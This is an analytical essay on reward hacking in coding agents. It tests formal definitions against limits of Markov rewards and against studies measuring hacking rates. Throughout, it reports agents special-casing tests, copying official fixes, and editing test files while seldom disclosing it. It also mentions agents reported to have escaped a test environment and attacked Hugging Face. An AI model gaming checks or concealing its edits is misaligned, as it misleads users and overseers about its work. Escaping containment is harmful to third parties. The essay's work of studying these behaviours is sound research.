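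Turner himself says that behaviour rarely reveals a motive, and that even a model's written reasoning is ambiguous when it mentions reward. OpenAI has since published a trace in which a model considers how to answer a survey so as to "maximize final reward". This may be evidence of reward-seeking, but it is ambiguous for the same reason. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) tries to get around the problem by changing what models believe. It starts from the familiar example of an agent that was supposed to collect a coin but learned to run to the right, because the coin was always there. Only moving the coin would show whether the agent had learned to collect it or just to run right.

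*11 open empirical problems in reward seeking*, a follow-up by members of the team, suggests that reward-seeking in current models is mostly an attempt to please the grader, with no further aim. If this is right, Turner's claim is too strong for today's models, although it may still hold for models that would tamper with the reward signal itself. Neither formal definition mentions motives, so this dispute doesn't change which policies count as hacking, but it does affect what we should expect a model to do when nobody is scoring it.

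### Hacks that work in more than one place

In August 2026, the AI researcher Beren Millidge distinguished two kinds of reward hack, which helps explain how a model can cheat without a proxy. The first is a peculiar sequence of moves that fits one reward function very closely, like those that early agents discovered in Atari games. He compares this kind to overfitting, in which a model learns the accidents of its training data. The second is a simple strategy that earns reward in many environments. Millidge puts the current behaviour of frontier models firmly in this second group. His example is the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face, apparently looking for answers.

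The CoastRunners boat probably belongs in the first group, since circling those three targets would be useless in any other game. A habit of searching for the answer key is useful in almost any task that has one, and a model may keep the habit in tasks that don't. That would fit Gui's finding that agents looked for official fixes that the study had removed. Cheating outside coding also rose 43 per cent in models trained partly on coding and mathematics, which suggests that the habit carries over, though harmless reasoning habits could have spread in the same way.

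Millidge goes further and calls "hacking" a misleading word, because the model is doing an excellent job of maximising the reward we gave it. That is a fair account of training on a faulty reward, but it is less convincing for a model that deletes tests in a user's project, where there is no reward to maximise. It also doesn't cover the perfect-labels experiment.

If the habit did begin with a faulty reward, we can apply the formal definitions to the training environment, where a proxy exists, and check whether the policy hacked there. This requires the training reward and a record of how the model behaved under it. The developer may have both, but a user who finds four tests missing has only the project folder and perhaps a session log.

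## Can intended behaviour be written as a Markov reward?

Even with the training reward and a full record of the run, a developer needs a true reward to apply either definition. Both definitions assume that the true reward is Markov, so what the user wants must be expressible as a sum of numbers, one for each step, determined by the state and action at that step. Reinforcement-learning researchers often assume that such a function exists. Richard Sutton's "reward hypothesis", put forward in 2004, holds that maximising the expected sum of a reward covers "all of what we mean by goals and purposes". *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) examined this idea mathematically and found tasks that no Markov reward can express.

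### Three kinds of task

They imagine a designer, Alice, who has a task in mind and writes a reward function to get a learning agent, Bob, to do it. Because the task and the reward are separate, we can ask whether the reward correctly expresses the task.

The answer depends on what counts as a task. Researchers often describe a task by its best policy, but this omits how the other policies compare. In a small grid with a goal square and a fire square, "reach the goal as fast as possible" doesn't specify whether walking into the fire is worse than never leaving the start. Abel and colleagues therefore consider three richer kinds of task. The coding examples in the table are illustrations.

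| Kind of task | What Alice specifies | What the reward has to do | Coding example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set of acceptable policies | Which policies are acceptable | Make all of them optimal and every other policy worse | Use any naming style, but keep to it |
| Policy ordering | A ranking of policies, which may leave some pairs uncompared | Give expected returns in the same order | Solving the problem beats admitting failure, which beats special-casing |
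| Trajectory ordering | A ranking of courses of action of a fixed length | Give returns in the same order | Fix the bug within 30 steps, or at least reproduce it within 20 |

A looser condition for sets of acceptable policies allows those policies to earn different returns, as long as each earns more than every unacceptable policy.

Abel and colleagues prove (Theorem 4.1) that, in finite environments with deterministic policies, each kind of task includes some that no Markov reward expresses. Some of these failures are trivial. If two policies differ only in a state that the agent never reaches, they earn the same return under every reward, so no reward can rank one above the other. Other failures involve choices that the agent does make.

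### Two files and two naming styles

Suppose an agent edits two files, one after the other. In each file it can name variables in snake_case (`total_value`) or camelCase (`totalValue`). The user accepts either style as long as both files use the same one. The reward depends only on the current file and the style chosen there, and the choice doesn't affect which files the agent visits. Let r(1, snake) be the reward for using snake_case in file 1, and so on.

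| File 1 | File 2 | Acceptable? | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| snake_case | snake_case | Yes | r(1, snake) + r(2, snake) |
| camelCase | camelCase | Yes | r(1, camel) + r(2, camel) |
| snake_case | camelCase | No | r(1, snake) + r(2, camel) |
| camelCase | snake_case | No | r(1, camel) + r(2, snake) |

The returns of the two consistent policies add up to the sum of all four rewards, and so do the returns of the two inconsistent policies. If both consistent policies earned more than both inconsistent ones, these two totals couldn't be equal. Discounting doesn't change this, because it multiplies both rewards for file 2 by the same factor.

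This example shows that each of the three kinds of task includes some that no Markov reward can express. The two consistent policies form a set of acceptable policies, and that set is itself a simple policy ordering. Because each policy here produces exactly one course of action, ordering the policies also orders the courses of action. Abel and colleagues use an abstract version with two states and two actions, and show that no choice of transition function or discount factor makes the task expressible. They also describe an agent on a grid that should always move in the same direction, whichever direction that is. If the state is just the agent's position, no Markov reward can express this task either.

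*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) gives an exact rule for such sets. A set of policies is the full set of optimal policies for some Markov reward if and only if each state has its own list of acceptable actions and the set consists of exactly the policies that keep to those lists. For the two files, both styles must be on each file's list, so the mixed projects are acceptable too.

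A reward of 1 for each file in snake_case would easily get the agent to produce a consistent project, and most users would be happy with the result. But this reward gives a project written entirely in camelCase a return of 0, and a mixed project a return of 1. If we used it as the true reward and an agent switched from mixed projects to all-camelCase ones, the true return would fall even though the user would be pleased. If the agent's proxy score rose at the same time, the switch would count as a reversal under the definition by Skalse and colleagues.

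Skalse and Abate argue that the reward has to rank imperfect policies correctly as well as identify the best one, because training aims for the best policy but rarely finds it in a complex environment.

The earlier answer-file example has the same structure, because the user wants the agent either to open the file and leave a note or to do neither. The same sum rules out a Markov reward if the state doesn't record whether the agent opened the file.

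Both examples rely on information missing from the state. A reward computed from the text of both files at submission could check whether the styles match.

### How many orderings can a reward express?

Skalse and colleagues counted the policy rankings that Markov rewards can produce in a process with two states, 0 and 1, and two actions, which send the agent to state 0 or state 1. The agent starts in either state with equal probability, and the discount factor is 0.5. There are four deterministic policies: always go to 0, always go to 1, stay in the current state, and switch every time. These policies can be ranked without ties in 24 ways, but Markov rewards can produce only 12 of these rankings.

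The visit counts explain the number. Writing R(0, 1) for the reward for choosing action 1 in state 0, the expected returns are

J(always 0) = 1.5 R(0, 0) + 0.5 R(1, 0)

J(always 1) = 1.5 R(1, 1) + 0.5 R(0, 1)

J(stay) = R(0, 0) + R(1, 1)

J(switch) = R(0, 1) + R(1, 0).

It follows that, whatever the rewards are,

J(always 0) + J(always 1) = 1.5 J(stay) + 0.5 J(switch).

The two "always" policies choose the same action in both states, like the consistent policies in the two-file example. Under the equation, they can't both beat the other two policies or both lose to them, which eliminates eight rankings. The equation also eliminates the four rankings that alternate between the two pairs and have "stay" at the top or bottom. One of these, from best to worst, is "stay", "always 1", "switch", "always 0".

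Abel and colleagues ran a broader test on small environments, typically with four states and three actions. For each setting, they drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies and checked whether any Markov reward could express each set. In nearly every setting, some sets could not be expressed, and more of them failed when the acceptable policies differed more from one another. They take this as evidence that inexpressible tasks aren't confined to contrived examples. But a random set of policies is rarely something a person would ask for, so neither experiment measures how often a Markov reward fails to express what people actually want.

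In principle, one could check whether a Markov reward can express the behaviour intended for a real task. Expected return is linear in visit counts, so each ranking that Alice requires becomes a linear inequality in the unknown rewards. Abel and colleagues give efficient algorithms that solve these inequalities and return a suitable reward, or show that none exists. The algorithms need a complete model of a finite environment and an explicit list of policies to compare, and nobody has either for a language model working in a software project.

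### Trade-offs, risk and possibility

*The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) reviews a result by Bowling and colleagues (2023) that a Markov reward can represent a preference over policies if and only if the preference satisfies five axioms. Four come from von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory of rational choice under uncertainty. The fifth, temporal γ-indifference, roughly concerns how the discount factor weighs earlier outcomes against later ones. Skalse and Abate consider such axioms difficult to use in practice, so they work out direct conditions for three classes of task.

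A **multi-objective** task has several reward functions and a rule for ranking policies by their expected returns on each. Skalse and Abate prove that a single Markov reward can reproduce the ranking only if the rule is equivalent to ranking policies by a weighted sum of those returns, with fixed weights. Suppose a company wants at least 95 per cent of an agent's submissions to be correct and, among agents that achieve this, prefers the one whose programs run fastest. A single Markov reward generally can't reproduce this ranking, because the value of speed depends on whether the agent has met the correctness threshold.

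| Policy | Share correct | Average speed score |
|---|---|---|
| Careful | 100% | 0 |
| Hasty | 90% | 1 |
| Coin flip between careful and hasty | 95% | 0.5 |

The company ranks the coin flip first, the careful policy second and the hasty policy last. Under any Markov reward, the coin flip's return is the average of the other two, so it can't be higher than both. Skalse and Abate show that a Markov reward can express a constraint like this only in degenerate cases, such as when every policy already satisfies it.

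A Markov reward also can't express strict priorities. A user may care about correctness first and use speed only to break ties. If correctness has a weight of 1,000, the agent would still lower its chance of being correct by 1 in 10,000 to gain a full point of speed. No larger weight solves this. By Theorem 1 of Skalse and colleagues, a reward that never reverses a ranking by correctness must rank policies exactly as correctness does, so it can't use speed to break ties.

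These limits concern averages over many runs. Within a single submission, a reward can combine correctness and speed in any way the designer likes. For example, it can equal the speed score if the program is correct and 0 otherwise.

In a **risk-sensitive** task, the user would accept a lower average in return for more certainty. Suppose one agent reliably fixes 5 bugs in a session, and another attempts a rewrite that fixes 11 bugs half the time and none otherwise. The rewrite has the higher average, 5.5, but a cautious user may well prefer the first agent. Economists often model such caution with a curve that flattens out, such as the square root of the number of bugs fixed. The reliable agent then scores √5, or about 2.24, and the rewrite averages half of √11, or about 1.66.

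Rewarding an agent separately for each bug it fixes is hard if the total reward should be the square root of the number of bugs fixed. The reward would have to be 1 for the first bug, about 0.41 for the second and about 0.32 for the third, so it would depend on how many bugs the agent had already fixed. Skalse and Abate prove (Theorem 2) that if two Markov rewards rank all courses of action in the same order, and the discount factor is at least 0.5, then their returns can differ only by a change of scale and an added constant. This rules out making one return the square root or logarithm of the other, or relating them by any of the other standard curves.

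However, Theorem 2 covers every conceivable sequence of states and actions, including ones that cannot occur in the given environment. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that the limit can disappear if we consider only the possible sequences. For example, in an environment shaped like a tree, only one route leads to each state. They object that the designer would need to know the environment in detail, and that the resulting reward wouldn't work in a different one. The designer of the Roman-numeral task doesn't need this knowledge. The whole reward arrives on submission, without discounting, so the designer can take the square root of the final score. The risk problem is therefore more serious for long sessions in which the agent earns its reward in pieces and the state doesn't include the running total.

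A **modal** task concerns what could happen as well as what does. Skalse and Abate give the example "you should always be *able* to return to the start state", an instruction an agent can follow without ever going back. A coding equivalent would be to keep the user's original files recoverable. Formally, a modal reward depends on the state, the action and the environment's transition function.

For any one project, a designer can replace the modal reward with an ordinary one by listing and penalising every state from which the agent could no longer restore the files. The list would be wrong for other projects, because whether a deletion is reversible depends on whether there is a backup. Skalse and Abate prove in general that an ordinary reward can match a modal one in each particular environment, but that no single ordinary reward matches it in all of them unless the modal reward didn't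 really depend on the transition function (Theorem 3). Abel and colleagues found something similar for some of the tasks they study, which a Markov reward can express in each of several environments separately, though no single Markov reward works in all of them.

Skalse and Abate think this defeats much of the purpose of reinforcement learning, which is supposed to work in environments the designer doesn't know. The problem is less serious for the formal definitions of reward hacking, because they apply to one environment at a time.

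### If the tests had been different

A user who distrusts the agent's Roman-numeral function might require that the agent would have written the same code if the tests had been different. This is similar to a modal requirement, but a modal reward depends on what the environment makes possible, while this requirement depends on what the agent would have done in another situation.

If the ten tests are fixed, no Markov reward can express the requirement. Suppose one agent always writes a general function, and another writes the same function for these ten tests but would hard-code the answers to any others. The two agents act identically in every state that occurs, so they have the same visit counts and earn the same return under any Markov reward, just like policies that differ only in an unreachable state.

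Varying the tests doesn't fully solve the problem. Suppose an evaluator flips a coin to choose between two sets of tests, and the agent can submit either of two correct programs, P and Q. The user wants the same program whichever set comes up. This has the same structure as the two-file example, with test sets in place of files and programs in place of naming styles. No Markov reward can make always submitting P and always submitting Q both score higher than the two policies whose choice depends on the tests. Adding more information about the run to the state wouldn't help, because no single run shows what the agent would have submitted with the other tests.

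People don't necessarily judge an agent by its current state alone. Abel and colleagues cite work by MacGlashan and others, who found that the rewards people give tend to depend on the agent's whole policy.

### What this means for special-casing

The instruction "do not special-case" covers several requirements, and a Markov reward can easily express some of them. Anyone can tell whether a finished program is general by reading or running it. In the Roman-numeral task, the reward on submission could be the share of all 3,999 numerals that the function converts correctly, minus a penalty if the function contains a table of the test answers. This is a Markov reward because the state includes the text of the files. A similar reward would penalise Codex's lookup-table compiler. Writing a good reward for a large program may be very hard, but for reasons other than the Markov property.

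The finished program may not show how the agent produced it, as when the agent copies a patch. But a Markov reward can penalize a forbidden act at the step where the agent commits it, so "never open the answer file" is easy to express. Problems arise when an act is wrong only in combination with another.

Suppose a user objects only if an agent both reads a project's later commits and submits a patch identical to the official one. Programmers have ordinary reasons to read later commits, and an agent could write an identical patch independently, so the user treats the other three combinations as equally good. By the time the agent submits, the state no longer shows whether it read the later commits.

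| Read later commits? | Patch submitted | User's view | Return with a charge of 1 for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | Different from the official fix | Fine | 0 |
| No | Same as the official fix | Fine | −1 |
| Yes | Different from the official fix | Fine | −1 |
| Yes | Same as the official fix | Copying | −2 |

No Markov reward can match the user's view exactly. By the same sum as before, if the three acceptable combinations have equal returns, copying must have that return too. A Markov reward can meet the looser condition, as the last column shows. Subtracting 1 for reading the commits and 1 for matching the official fix ranks copying last. But it also penalises agents that did nothing wrong, and an honest agent that moved from an unusual patch to the official one would appear to get worse. A blanket ban on `git log` similarly penalises innocent agents.

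Reinforcement learning doesn't have to use a single Markov reward. Skalse and Abate point to existing algorithms for multi-objective, risk-sensitive and some modal tasks. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) compares what 17 ways of specifying an objective can express, including one based on temporal logic. A designer who used one of the alternatives to state what the user wants would have to adapt the definitions of reward hacking, which compare the expected returns of two Markov rewards.

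Someone who needs only one program has little reason to care what the agent would have done with other tests. If the function converts all 3,999 numerals, that user loses nothing even if the agent would have hard-coded the answers to an easier set. A developer deciding whether to release the agent has more reason to care, because other users will give it other tests. The developer could learn most of what they need to know by running the agent on many test sets. The hard-coded programs would then appear, and they would score lower under an ordinary reward for generality. The only demand a Markov reward still couldn't express is that the code be identical across test sets, and few users would insist on that if every version worked.

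## Does a reward that sees the whole history answer the objection?

The two-file example works only because the state no longer includes the first file's naming style once the agent has moved on to the second. Defenders of the framework can reply that a language model doesn't work from such a state. Before each step, it normally receives the user's request, all its previous commands and their output.

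Researchers who train language models often define the state to include the whole history. In *Hista and Numca* (2026), the state is the whole sequence of tokens (words or parts of words) so far, and the only reward comes when the text ends. *STEP* (2025) defines an agent's state as the task, the history of its interactions and its current observation, such as a screenshot.

If the state is the full transcript, any score of a finished transcript is a Markov reward. The designer can give the whole score at the last step, because the state and the action together then contain everything the agent has read and written. So whether a reward is Markov or history-based can depend on whether the state is defined as the transcript or as the current files.

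### The two files again

With the transcript as the state, the agent can be in either of two states when it reaches file 2, depending on what it did in file 1. The designer can set the rewards for file 2 separately in each:

| Transcript so far | Reward for snake_case in file 2 | Reward for camelCase in file 2 |
|---|---|---|
| File 1 uses snake_case | 1 | 0 |
| File 1 uses camelCase | 0 | 1 |

If file 1 earns no reward, both consistent projects have a return of 1 and both mixed projects have a return of 0, as the user wanted. The earlier proof assumed that snake_case in file 2 earns the same reward whatever the agent did in file 1, which is no longer true.

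Gaon and Brafman (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Markovian Rewards*, give the example of a robot that is rewarded for bringing coffee only if someone has asked for it and hasn't yet been served. The reward is non-Markov if the state records only current requests and deliveries, but it becomes Markov if the state also records unserved requests.

Some coding rewards already depend on history. *COBALT* (2026), a method for training models to write programs over several turns, includes a reward of 0.1 × (the new program's pass rate − the best earlier pass rate). A program that passes 60 per cent of the tests earns 0.02 if the best earlier program passed 40 per cent, and −0.02 if it passed 80 per cent. This reward is a function of the transcript rather than of the current program alone.

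Access to the history doesn't make a reward safe. In preliminary studies for *COBALT*, using the pass rate itself as the reward encouraged models to keep producing partially correct programs. The final version gives 1 for passing every test and only 0.2 for passing at least half but not all, and adds the improvement reward to that score.

### Remembering only what matters

Abel and colleagues studied Markov rewards because they doubted that general history-based rewards are a reasonable target for learning. Their concern was that the number of possible histories grows very quickly with length. An agent with ten possible actions at each step has 10³⁰ possible sequences of 30 actions.

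A reward machine avoids most of this by storing only the part of the history that affects the reward. It is a small set of memory states with rules for moving between them. A labelling function identifies which relevant events have just happened, and the machine uses these labels to update its memory and output a reward. Toro Icarte and colleagues introduced the idea in 2018, according to *Pushdown Reward Machines for Reinforcement Learning* (2025). The main property, given in *RM-VLM* (2026), is that a reward which isn't Markov in the environment's state becomes Markov in the combination of that state and the machine's memory.

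The copied-patch example needs a machine that records only whether the agent has read the later commits. It starts in the state "not read" and moves to "read" if the agent looks at them. When the agent submits a patch, the machine gives a reward of −1 if it is in "read" and the patch is identical to the official one, and 0 otherwise. This matches the user's view exactly, without penalising an agent that only read the commits or one that wrote the same patch independently.

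A basic reward machine can't represent noisy rewards, so *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) extends it to draw rewards from probability distributions. A reward for a program's measured speed would need a similar extension, since timings vary from run to run.

The labels are a bigger problem. *Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines* (2026) notes that without a suitable labelling function, an ordinary reward machine can't even represent Markov tasks. The machine can combine two events correctly once it has the labels, but someone has to decide what the labels should cover. In the copied-patch example, Gui and Ludwig and colleagues disagree about whether running `git log --all` counts as reading later commits.

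Some researchers try to learn the reward machine instead of writing it by hand. In *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories*, Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay (2026) say that writing the machine and its labelling function by hand could be "a daunting task". Their method infers the machine from information about states and a policy, without using rewards or labels. They demonstrate it in grid worlds, which are far simpler than software projects. The method also relies on behaviour that already carries out the task, so for coding it would need examples from someone who codes as the user wants.

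Even a well-specified reward may not teach an agent to keep track of the relevant history. *When Does Reward Teach State?* (2026) describes a preliminary test in which a language-model agent received a hidden-state task as text. Within the training budget, the model learned the local part of the task but not the running count it also needed. This failure is a training problem and doesn't count against the definitions of hacking, which compare only the resulting policies.

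### A reward for whatever the user intended

Another reply is that a reward function always exists for the behaviour we want. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) gives a short proof. Let H be the set of histories in which the agent behaves as the user intends. The agent receives a reward every few steps if and only if its history belongs to H. As long as H isn't empty, every optimal policy for this reward produces intended behaviour with probability 1.

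Skalse and colleagues give a Markov version in an appendix. For any policy π, the reward is 0 for each action that π might take in the current state and −1 for every other action. No policy can earn more than 0, and π earns 0, so π is optimal.

This result is weaker than it sounds. The construction makes π the only optimal policy if π is deterministic. But a language model typically gives every token at least a tiny probability, so the construction sets every reward to 0. Every policy is then optimal, including one that special-cases every problem.

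The set H has a similar weakness. If H contains only runs that end with a working Roman-numeral converter, the reward is the earlier all-or-nothing true reward, under which switching from the honest failure to the special-cased function isn't a hack. If we add honest failures to H, the special-cased function does score lower, but an agent that could solve the problem gets the same reward for admitting failure. Hackability depends on the full ranking of outcomes, and a reward with only two levels can't rank solving the problem above admitting failure and admitting failure above special-casing.

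A defender can answer the objection by giving each transcript a reward, such as 1 for a solution, 0.5 for an honest failure and 0 for special-casing. All policies can then be ranked by their average reward, and the reward is Markov if the state is the whole transcript.

But now the framework risks becoming empty. Special-casing counts as a hack because it lowers the true return, which it does because we gave special-cased transcripts a low reward, and we did that because the user didn't want them. The reward records a judgement that someone has already made. It can't settle whether the table of all 3,999 numerals is a hack, since we can't assign that transcript a reward until we decide whether the table is acceptable.

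Leike and colleagues face the same difficulty when they discuss reward hacking. They say that one has to separate loopholes from creative solutions that people would welcome, such as Move 37, a move by the Go program AlphaGo that no human would have recommended. A reward based on H would have to tell the two apart in every case.

The best answer to the charge of emptiness is that the proof only shows that a suitable reward exists. Leike and colleagues propose to learn a reward from the user's feedback rather than write H down. They assume that a model can learn people's intentions accurately enough and that judging an outcome is often easier than producing it. A learned reward isn't empty, because it makes predictions that people can check about runs nobody has judged yet. Leike and colleagues acknowledge that the reward model may be too small, need too much data or generalise badly, and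 that the trained agent may still not behave as intended.

However, a learned reward is only an estimate of what the user wants, so it is another proxy. Leike and colleagues reproduce a result from Atari games in which an agent was trained on a fixed reward model, and the model's estimate of the agent's performance kept rising while the game score fell sharply. The researchers could see this because the game had its own score. A request to fix a bug and keep the code easy to maintain has no such score, so someone would have to judge the results again.

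### What the user's preferences must be like

Giving every transcript a number also assumes that the user's preferences are consistent enough to produce one. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) works out exactly what this requires, starting from preferences over histories and over gambles between histories, such as a 50 per cent chance of each of two histories. The table sets out the five axioms mentioned in the previous section, with coding examples.

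| Axiom | What it requires | A wish that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | The user can compare any two options, even if only to call them equally good | The user has no view on whether a full table of numerals is better than an honest failure |
| Transitivity | If A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C | Three reviewers choose between patches by majority vote, and P beats Q, Q beats R, and R beats P |
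| Independence | Mixing two options with the same third option, in the same proportions, doesn't change which is better | At least 95 per cent of submissions must be correct, and speed matters only after that |
| Continuity | If A is better than B, and B than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B | Correctness always comes first, and speed only breaks ties |
| Temporal γ-indifference | Adding the same first step to two continuations multiplies the strength of preference between them by a discount factor between 0 and 1 | Both files must use the same naming style |

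Under the fifth axiom, a first step can weaken or remove a preference but never reverse it. This rules out the naming-style preference. The user wants file 2 to match file 1, so changing file 1 from snake_case to camelCase reverses which style the user prefers in file 2.

The first four axioms are already enough for a history-based reward. They guarantee a function u that gives each history a number, such that the user always prefers the option with the higher average. The reward for a new step t after a history h can then be

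r(t; h) = u(h followed by t) − u(h).

If we sum the rewards over an episode without discounting, the intermediate values cancel, leaving the value of the final history minus the value of the empty one. The agent's total reward is therefore how much the user values the whole run. Bowling and colleagues warn that this reward requires complete memory of the history, which a limited agent or observer may not have. A saved transcript provides much of that memory.

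A reward that depends on the whole history can therefore represent preferences that break only the fifth axiom, such as the naming-style rule, but it doesn't help with preferences that break any of the first four.

The company from the previous section shows why. Its careful policy is always correct but slow, and its hasty policy is fast but only 90 per cent correct, so it prefers the careful one. Mixing each policy equally with the careful one leaves the careful policy unchanged but turns the hasty one into a coin flip between the two, which is 95 per cent correct and faster than the careful policy. The company now prefers the coin flip, so independence fails. Continuity fails too, because any gamble between the coin flip and the hasty policy that includes some chance of the hasty one falls below 95 per cent, so none is exactly as good as the careful policy. Bowling and colleagues use a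 similar example to show that constraints on averages can break both axioms.

A defender may doubt that the company really wants a fixed threshold. It would probably accept 94.9 per cent in return for a huge gain in speed, in which case a weighted trade-off describes its wishes better. That seems right for many rules of thumb, but it is less convincing when the threshold comes from a contract or a regulation, where 94.9 per cent counts as a failure however fast the code runs.

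Completeness matters most when the user's intention doesn't settle whether an agent cheated. Bowling and colleagues distinguish being indifferent between two options from having no preference at all. A user who is indifferent between the full table and a general function should prefer the table if its comments are slightly improved, but a user who has never formed a view might still have no preference. A reward function still has to assign numbers to both programs, which would suggest a preference that the user doesn't have.

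The framework of Bowling and colleagues also excludes some wishes before its axioms apply. It assumes that two policies are equally good if they produce the same distribution of histories. The earlier wish for an agent that would have written the same code if the tests had been different conflicts with this assumption.

A transcript can also leave out relevant facts, such as whether a file the agent deleted has a backup. Bowling and colleagues allow for this by letting the reward depend on the designer's observations, which may include more than the agent saw.

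### What survives without a Markov reward

The definition of a hackable pair requires much weaker assumptions than the theorems about it. Skalse and colleagues note that their definitions depend only on how the two reward functions order the policies. If the company can rank its policies, we can look for a reversal even though no reward function reproduces its ranking. Switching from the careful policy to the hasty one is a reversal, because it raises a proxy that measures speed but moves down the company's ranking. If a user has no view on two policies, we can't check that pair for a reversal, but we can still check the others.

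Theorem 1 shows that unhackable proxies are rare, but Skalse and colleagues prove it only for Markov rewards. The extension below is not in their paper, but it uses their mixing argument for policies that can depend on the history.

The argument mixes the best and worst policies and assumes that the mixture's expected return is the weighted average of theirs. This is true for any reward that assigns a number to each complete history, Markov or not, because expected return is linear in the probabilities of the histories. If transcripts have a maximum length, the rest of the argument works as before, so two history-based rewards that are unhackable and non-trivial over all history-dependent policies must rank those policies in the same order.

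Letting the reward depend on the whole history removes the two-file objection but does not make safe proxies easier to find. Suppose the true reward is 1 for a consistent project and 0 for a mixed one. The proxy is the same, except that it gives only 0.9 if both files use camelCase. An agent that always uses camelCase earns 0.9 on the proxy and 1 on the true reward. An agent that uses snake_case in both files 95 per cent of the time, and mixes the styles otherwise, averages 0.95 on both. Switching from the first agent to the second raises the proxy reward but lowers the true reward. The small difference in how the proxy rewards the two styles causes this reversal.

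The argument fails for goals that aren't averages over histories. A history-based reward can still express some kinds of caution. If the user values each session at the square root of the number of bugs fixed, the reward can be that amount, given at the end. But suppose a developer scores an agent by the average number of bugs it fixes minus three times the variance, because customers dislike unpredictable results. An agent that always fixes 4 bugs scores 4, and one that always fixes 6 scores 6. An agent that flips a coin between these two policies has an average of 5 and a variance of 1, so it scores 2, less than either. Under any reward for individual histories, its expected return would be halfway between theirs, so it could not be lower than both.

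Bowling and colleagues discuss a similar goal, in which an agent first receives a random reward and then chooses between a higher average and a lower variance. They say that adding information to the state solves the problem. This makes the best policy optimal, but a penalty on variance can still rank the other policies in ways that no history-based reward can.

Once scores don't have to be averages, useful unhackable proxies are easy to construct. Suppose the true goal is the share of problems an agent solves correctly, and the proxy is 1 if that share is at least 95 per cent and 0 otherwise. Changing the policy can raise the proxy only if it also raises the share, so the proxy is unhackable. The two scores don't rank all policies the same way, since both 96 and 99 per cent give a proxy score of 1. Theorem 1 doesn't rule out this pair because the proxy scores the policy as a whole, not its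 individual runs. The proxy is still hard to use in practice because someone has to know whether each solution is correct.

The table applies the same reasoning to the other parts of the framework.

| Part of the framework | With history-based rewards | With only a ranking of policies |
|---|---|---|
| Hackable pair (Skalse and colleagues) | Survives | Survives |
| Worse than the base policy (Laidlaw and colleagues) | Survives | Survives |
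| Correlation between proxy and true reward (Laidlaw and colleagues) | Survives, treating each complete transcript as one action | Fails, because a correlation needs numbers |
| Theorem 1: unhackable, non-trivial rewards must be equivalent | Survives for all history-dependent policies | Fails, as the 95 per cent proxy shows |
| Theorem 2: finite policy sets allow other unhackable rewards | Survives, with the corrected condition applied to the probabilities of transcripts | Survives if there are at least three policies, because we can always add or remove a tie |

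Whether Theorem 1 applies to an actual neural network may depend on how finely we describe the network's behavior. If each possible text counts as a separate state, a network probably has too few weights for its policies to contain an open set. But if we record only whether the agent submits a general solution, an honest failure or a special-cased function, its policy is three probabilities that add up to 1. A network could plausibly reach every combination of probabilities close to its current one, and those combinations would form an open set. Theorem 1 would then apply to any two rewards that depend only on the kind of submission. Nobody has established how detailed the description can become before the theorem stops applying.

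The proxy and the true reward can also conflict when a network's policies contain no open set. Suppose both expected returns change smoothly as we adjust the network's weights. At any setting where neither return is flat, one direction of adjustment raises the proxy return fastest and one raises the true return fastest. If these directions differ, some small adjustment raises the proxy return and lowers the true return. A proxy is therefore unhackable only if the two directions agree at every such setting. Such agreement between a test suite and a user's wishes would be a remarkable coincidence, although no theorem rules it out.

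## Can hacking be identified without a true reward?

Researchers routinely publish reward-hacking rates for coding agents without using a true reward. They replace it with something easier to check, such as a list of forbidden acts, a planted shortcut or a test that no legitimate solution should pass. These substitutes settle many cases that the formal definitions leave open, but someone still has to decide beforehand what counts as a hack.

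### Listing the forbidden acts

An act-based definition counts certain acts as hacking regardless of the score. Gomez (2026), in *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?*, counted a run as a hack if the agent hard-coded an answer or changed the test script or the file of test cases, even if the submitted program was correct.

The August 2026 study tested whether agents cheat less when they have a way to report a faulty test. Eight models each attempted EvilGenie's nine problems with faulty tests five times per condition. With no intervention, they hacked in 23.6 per cent of runs. A short instruction not to hack lowered this to 16.9 per cent. With both a written policy against hacking and a tool for reporting problems to a human, the rate was 5.3 per cent.

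Gomez gives three reasons for judging acts instead of outcomes. First, researchers can fix a list of acts before they see any results, whereas an outcome-based definition depends on who decides which programs are correct. Second, the list matches the policy the agents received, since policies naturally describe actions. Third, Gabor and colleagues had resolved a similar case in EvilGenie the same way.

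The worry about who decides correctness is less serious for these problems than it sounds. Gomez needed to know which programs were correct anyway, so two language models separately wrote rules for checking answers, using only the problem statements. The first model's rules gave a different result from the recorded one in 424 of 1,800 runs, usually because the faulty tests had rejected a correct program. The second model's rules matched the study's final verdict in 398 of those runs. Gomez traced the other 26 to outdated data, objections about the agent's behaviour, and two programs that could not be reconstructed, and none to a real difference between the rules. An outcome-based definition would therefore have been nearly as stable here, though it would be far harder to apply to a request for code that is easy to maintain.

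Gomez used a language-model judge, which read the final program, and an automatic check for changes to the test files to detect the two acts. Together they flagged 193 runs in the four main conditions, but both flagged only two of them. The judge labeled 93 of the 95 runs with edited tests legitimate or heuristic, mostly by design, because it was not shown what the agent did to the test files. The two detectors measure different acts, so neither can confirm the other's results.

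In 70 of the 95 runs with edited tests, the submitted program was correct. In ten, the program was wrong but passed the edited tests. In the other 15, the program was wrong and still failed, or nobody could classify the run. Not counting the 70 runs with correct programs as hacking would lower the baseline hacking rate from 23.6 to about 15 per cent, and the rate with both interventions from 5.3 to about 4 per cent. The interventions look about equally effective either way, but the choice matters much more for some models. Gemini 3.5 Flash edited the tests in 24 runs and submitted a correct program in 23 of them.

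It is debatable whether those 70 runs count as reward hacking, and the policy that Gomez gave the agents supports both answers. It defines reward hacking as getting a passing score without a correct, general solution, and these agents had such a solution. But it also prohibits changing the tests' expected values. The best argument for counting the edits is that the agents mentioned them in the submitted answer in only 3 of the 95 runs, and a user who sees all the tests pass would want to know that the agent had rewritten some of them.

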